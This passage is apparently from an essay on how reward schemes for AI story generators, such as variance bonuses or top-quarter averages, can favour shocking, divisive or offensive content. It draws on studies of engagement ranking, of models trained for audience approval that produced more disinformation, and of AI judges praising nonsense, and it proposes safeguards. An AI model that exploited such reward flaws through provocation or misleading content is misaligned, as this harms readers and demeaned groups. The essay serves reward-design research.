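The flaw exists whether or not ratings form two groups. A small drop in one reader's rating raises the reward if that rating is already more than 1/λ standard deviations below the mean. If λ is 2 and ratings follow a bell curve, 31% of readers have ratings that low.

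Measuring only the spread above the mean, with deviations below it counted as zero, would not fully fix this. When detractors lower their ratings, the mean falls too, which leaves the fans further above it. With two groups, lower ratings from detractors still raise the score once λ exceeds 1/√p, which is 1.58 for B.

### What the top-quarter average leaves out

The average rating from a work's most enthusiastic quarter of readers doesn't have this flaw, because it can't rise when detractors lower their ratings. But if fans fill that quarter, the average doesn't fall either, so a tiny gain in fans' enthusiasm can raise it even if everyone else likes the work much less.

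Suppose the keenest quarter of readers would give a horror story a 9 and the rest would give it a 6. Adding a torture scene raises the keenest readers' rating to 9.1 and lowers everyone else's to 2. The mean drops from 6.75 to 3.8, but the top-quarter reward rises by 0.1. If both versions were equally likely before training, training on that reward with a KL penalty of β = 0.05 would make the version with the torture scene about seven times as likely as the version without it.

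### Cheap ways to divide readers

*Shock Advertising* (Urwin and Venter, 2014) lists seven kinds of shock that advertisers use: disgusting images, sexual references, obscenity, vulgarity, indecency, moral offensiveness and religious taboos. A story generator could use all of them. It could also flatter one political or national group at the expense of another, or write text so obscure that some readers mistake the obscurity for depth.

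Offence may be particularly easy for a reward model to learn. *SemEval-2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) collected ratings of 10,000 short texts, mostly tweets and jokes, from 20 Americans per text. Raters agreed more about how offensive a text was (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52) than about how funny it was (0.12).

Meaney and colleagues also ran a contest to predict which jokes had unusually divided humor ratings. The winning team was right 49% of the time, while answering "not divided" for every joke would have been right 55% of the time. The contest used a different measure, which favored teams that found more of the divided jokes. Five of the leading teams had exactly the scores they would have gotten by calling every joke divided. Newer models may do better, but a reward model that can't recognize real differences in humor could easily rely on cues such as slurs instead.

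AI judges can rate incoherent text as good writing. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich gave OpenAI's models variations on a plain description of a man walking in the rain. Even with their reasoning features on, GPT-5 and its successors up to GPT-5.4 gave high marks for literary quality to near-nonsense that included the phrase "photons whispering prayers".

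Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who wasn't involved in the work, doubted that people are so different from AI judges. If they are, a panel that mixes the two could create a false split. Nonsense that gets a 9 from the AI half and a 2 from the human half would look like a polarizing work, with AI scores filling the top quarter of its ratings.

An offensive subject can also split raters who interpret the question differently. Suppose everyone thinks a story's prose deserves a 9 and its subject matter a 1. If half of them rate the prose and half rate the subject, the story gets a mean of 5 and an SD of 4, even though they all agree about both the prose and the subject.

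### Systems that reward reactions

Social media companies have rewarded reactions for years. In April 2023, Twitter was ranking tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten latest from accounts they followed.

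The tweets the system chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24. Users valued the system's choices very slightly more overall, but they valued the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18 standard deviations. An angry reply counts as engagement even if the user would rather not have seen the tweet. A fiction app that trained its model on comments or reading time could have the same problem.

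Twitter's system didn't reward disagreement as such, and offensive content can spread even when a system rewards approval. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) had six language models complete 10,000 joke setups, five times each. They used a scorer trained on Reddit votes to pick the funniest version of each joke. Among the selected jokes, stereotypical and toxic ones tended to score higher for humor. In a separate test, an AI judge rated 81% of strongly stereotypical jokes hilarious, compared with 69% of those without stereotypes.

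The evidence from human readers is weaker. Stereotypes appeared in 8 of the 39 satirical headlines by GPT-4 that people found funny (21%) and in 5 of the other 55 (9%), a difference that could be due to chance. The toxicity results for headlines are hard to interpret because the detector also marked about 82% of the original, serious headlines as toxic.

Asking the models not to be offensive reduced the share of stereotypical jokes only modestly, from 61% to 52% for one model and from 61% to 44% for another, and barely changed the share of toxic jokes. The setups came from jokes that originally had stereotypical punchlines, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary requests.

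El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, to win over a simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by an OpenAI model. In training, they kept whichever message most of the audience preferred. With one training method, the Qwen model's social media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The Llama model's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In messages for election candidates, both models used more populist rhetoric after training.

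A developer who drops the variance bonus therefore still has to check for provocation, because winning approval can encourage it too.

### Does shock work in advertising?

*Does It Pay to Shock?* (Dahl, Frankenberger and Manchanda, 2003) tested shock in advertising more directly. It found that shocking HIV-prevention ads held students' attention better, were easier to remember and had a positive effect on their behavior. That may be enough for a health campaign, but it doesn't show that people admired the ads.

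Urwin and Venter's results were less favorable to shock advertising. They showed 300 students in Johannesburg five shocking ads, mostly for invented brands. About two minutes later, students most often remembered nothing about three of the ads and only the imagery from the other two. Nearly half wanted to forget an ad that showed the Pope kissing a Muslim religious leader. Urwin and Venter conclude that shock advertising is obsolete, but they had no ordinary ads for comparison and no earlier results that could show a decline.

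Sexual content in ads can divide people without pleasing them more on average. *The effect of exposure to sexual appeals in advertisements* (2018) combines the results of many experiments. On average, sexual content had no clear effect on how much people liked an ad, but men liked such ads more, by 0.27 standard deviations, and women liked them less, by 0.38. People remembered the ads better, but they didn't remember the brands any better and were no more likely to buy.

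If the audience is half men and half women, and both like ordinary ads equally, those figures imply that sexual content lowers the mean by about 0.06 standard deviations and widens the overall spread by about 5%. A variance bonus with λ above about 1.1 would reward adding sexual content.

Stronger content doesn't necessarily produce a stronger benefit. Ohio State University's *Sex and violence may not really sell products* describes another review of experiments, by Lull and Bushman, in which ads with stronger sexual content gave people worse opinions of the brand. Shock can also change behavior in ways unrelated to liking the ad. HEC Paris' *Disgust in Ads Isn't Just About Shock* reports that physical disgust encourages people to buy things for status, moral disgust makes them more generous, and people rarely notice either effect.

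### When offence is part of the art

Some works need to disturb people. Fear, grief and disgust hold attention, feel intense and stay in the memory, which makes them useful to artists. Knowing that a story is fiction keeps these emotions at a safe distance. A good writer then makes them rewarding, perhaps by mixing dread with hope, describing a terrible event beautifully or giving suffering a meaning. A gory scene that does none of this may quicken a reader's pulse just as much but offers little else.

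Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* (1955) is a test case. Its narrator is an eloquent man who abuses a 12-year-old girl, and much of the novel's power comes from the reader's discomfort at being charmed by him. Graham Greene named it one of the best books of the year, while John Gordon, editor of the *Sunday Express*, called it the filthiest book he had ever read. The material that offended Gordon is essential to the novel.

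A developer could test a generated story by giving one random group of readers a version with the offensive scene and another group a version without it. If the top ratings are equally high in both groups, the scene has only added detractors. If they are lower without the scene, it contributes something that fans value, though the developer still has to decide whether that justifies its effect on other readers.

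### Organized voting

Public ratings add another problem because some people vote to move the score rather than describe their reaction. Stephen Follows, in *How one-star and ten-star votes break IMDb's user score*, examined 85 million votes on 73,000 films. Follows flagged a film if its share of one-star or ten-star votes was at least two standard deviations above the norm for films with similar scores in the same country. More than 10% of films met this test, war films most often.

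Not all of those films were targets of a campaign. If the shares followed a bell curve, ordinary variation alone would push about 2.3% of films past each threshold, so up to 4.6% would be flagged. Films with too many votes at both ends, which Follows calls "collision voting", may also just be polarizing, because the pattern of votes can't show whether people meant them.

The next table shows what organized voting does to different rewards. It starts with a story that 1,000 readers all rate 7:

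| Votes added | Mean | Mean + 2 × SD | Top-quarter average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 200 ones | 6.0 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| 200 tens | 7.5 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| 200 of each | 6.6 | 11.6 | 8.7 |

Under this variance bonus, 200 one-star votes raise the story's score more than 200 ten-star votes do. One-star votes don't affect the top-quarter average in this example, but ten-star votes easily raise it, and a campaign whose ten-star votes made up a quarter of the total could push it to 10.

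The drama-documentary series *Queen Cleopatra* shows how lopsided real votes can be. It scores 1.2 on IMDb, where 93.7% of its 88,000 votes are one-star, although critics gave it a middling 45 out of 100 on Metacritic. Its director, Tina Gharavi, told Follows that the votes were part of a coordinated campaign against the casting of a Black actor as Cleopatra. When she complained, IMDb replied that the rating was correct and that its method included safeguards.

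Those safeguards consist of a secret formula that adjusts for extreme voting. The official score is lower than the plain average for nearly four in five films, but for *The Goat Life* it is higher, at 7.1 instead of 5.7. A similar correction would be risky for a developer looking for polarizing works, because it would give less weight to the votes of real fans and detractors. The developer could deal with organized voting more directly by paying randomly chosen people to read each story and asking them a question about its ending before they rate it.

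### What would safeguards have done to *Lolita*?

**A floor on low ratings.** A developer could refuse to reward any story that more than, say, 15% of readers rate 1. That would exclude the shocking work S, which 80% of readers rate 1, and keep B. *Lolita* would probably have failed this test with the general public of 1955. Several American publishers rejected it, and a Paris firm known for pornography published it instead. A floor would also let any organized group veto a story. In the table above, 200 hostile votes would exclude a story that every real reader rated 7.

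A milder version counts every rating below 4 as a 4 before calculating the spread. The reward then can't rise when a detractor's rating drops from 4 to 1, but it can still rise when lukewarm readers' ratings drop to 4.

The developer could add a quality gate, rewarding a spread in ratings only after a story passes on criteria that experts tend to agree about, such as whether it follows the prompt. The developer would need to choose those criteria carefully. Raters agree fairly well about offensiveness, for example, but a gate based on it would have rejected *Lolita*. A gate for competent prose should have let the novel through, but even then the experts weren't unanimous. Orville Prescott of the *New York Times* found it pretentious and dull as well as repulsive. A strict test of whether each sentence makes sense would catch much of Heilig's nonsense, but it would also reject *Finnegans Wake*.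 AI judges that rate nonsense highly shouldn't be the only ones deciding which stories pass.

The reward might require a story to win fans in several different groups, for example at least 10% of readers in each. This would stop a model from earning rewards by flattering one political camp. Asking people what they want to see may not prevent that. When Milli and colleagues reranked tweets by users' stated preferences, hostility fell mainly because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

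*Lolita* might have passed if the groups were men and women, since Dorothy Parker and Greene both admired it, but it might have failed if they were writers and everyone else. The rule most disadvantages works made for a particular community, and it would let voters in one country block a series like *Queen Cleopatra*.

Ratings could be delayed or repeated, because a month later readers may no longer care about a twist that relied on shock. Counting only enthusiasm that lasts would reduce the reward for such stories. *Lolita*, by contrast, is worth rereading. Elizabeth Janeway, who reviewed it for the *New York Times* in 1958, found it extremely funny the first time and extremely sad the second. A single number might have missed that change, so readers should also say what they now think of the story. But waiting does little to reduce hatred, because someone who found the subject intolerable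 may feel just as strongly a month later. Delayed ratings also leave out readers who don't come back, and they may be the ones who were most upset.

Letting readers see a description of the difficult material before they decide whether to take part would make ratings depend less on whether people accept the subject. Lull and Bushman's review is consistent with this, since it found that violent ads worked best during violent programs.

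Asking readers for consent protects them, but it also changes the ratings. If 90% of S's fans and 20% of its detractors agreed to read it, its mean rating would rise from 2.6 to 5.2. The developer would therefore have to compare S with other stories rated by the same volunteers and record how many people declined.

A warning that mentioned only sexual content could have attracted the wrong readers to *Lolita*. Nabokov wrote that some people began the book expecting pornography and gave up in boredom when the erotic scenes stopped. A useful description would have to explain how the novel treats its subject. Even then, only the people who read a story have consented to it. When a popular story demeans a group, the stereotype can harm members of that group who never agreed to read the story.
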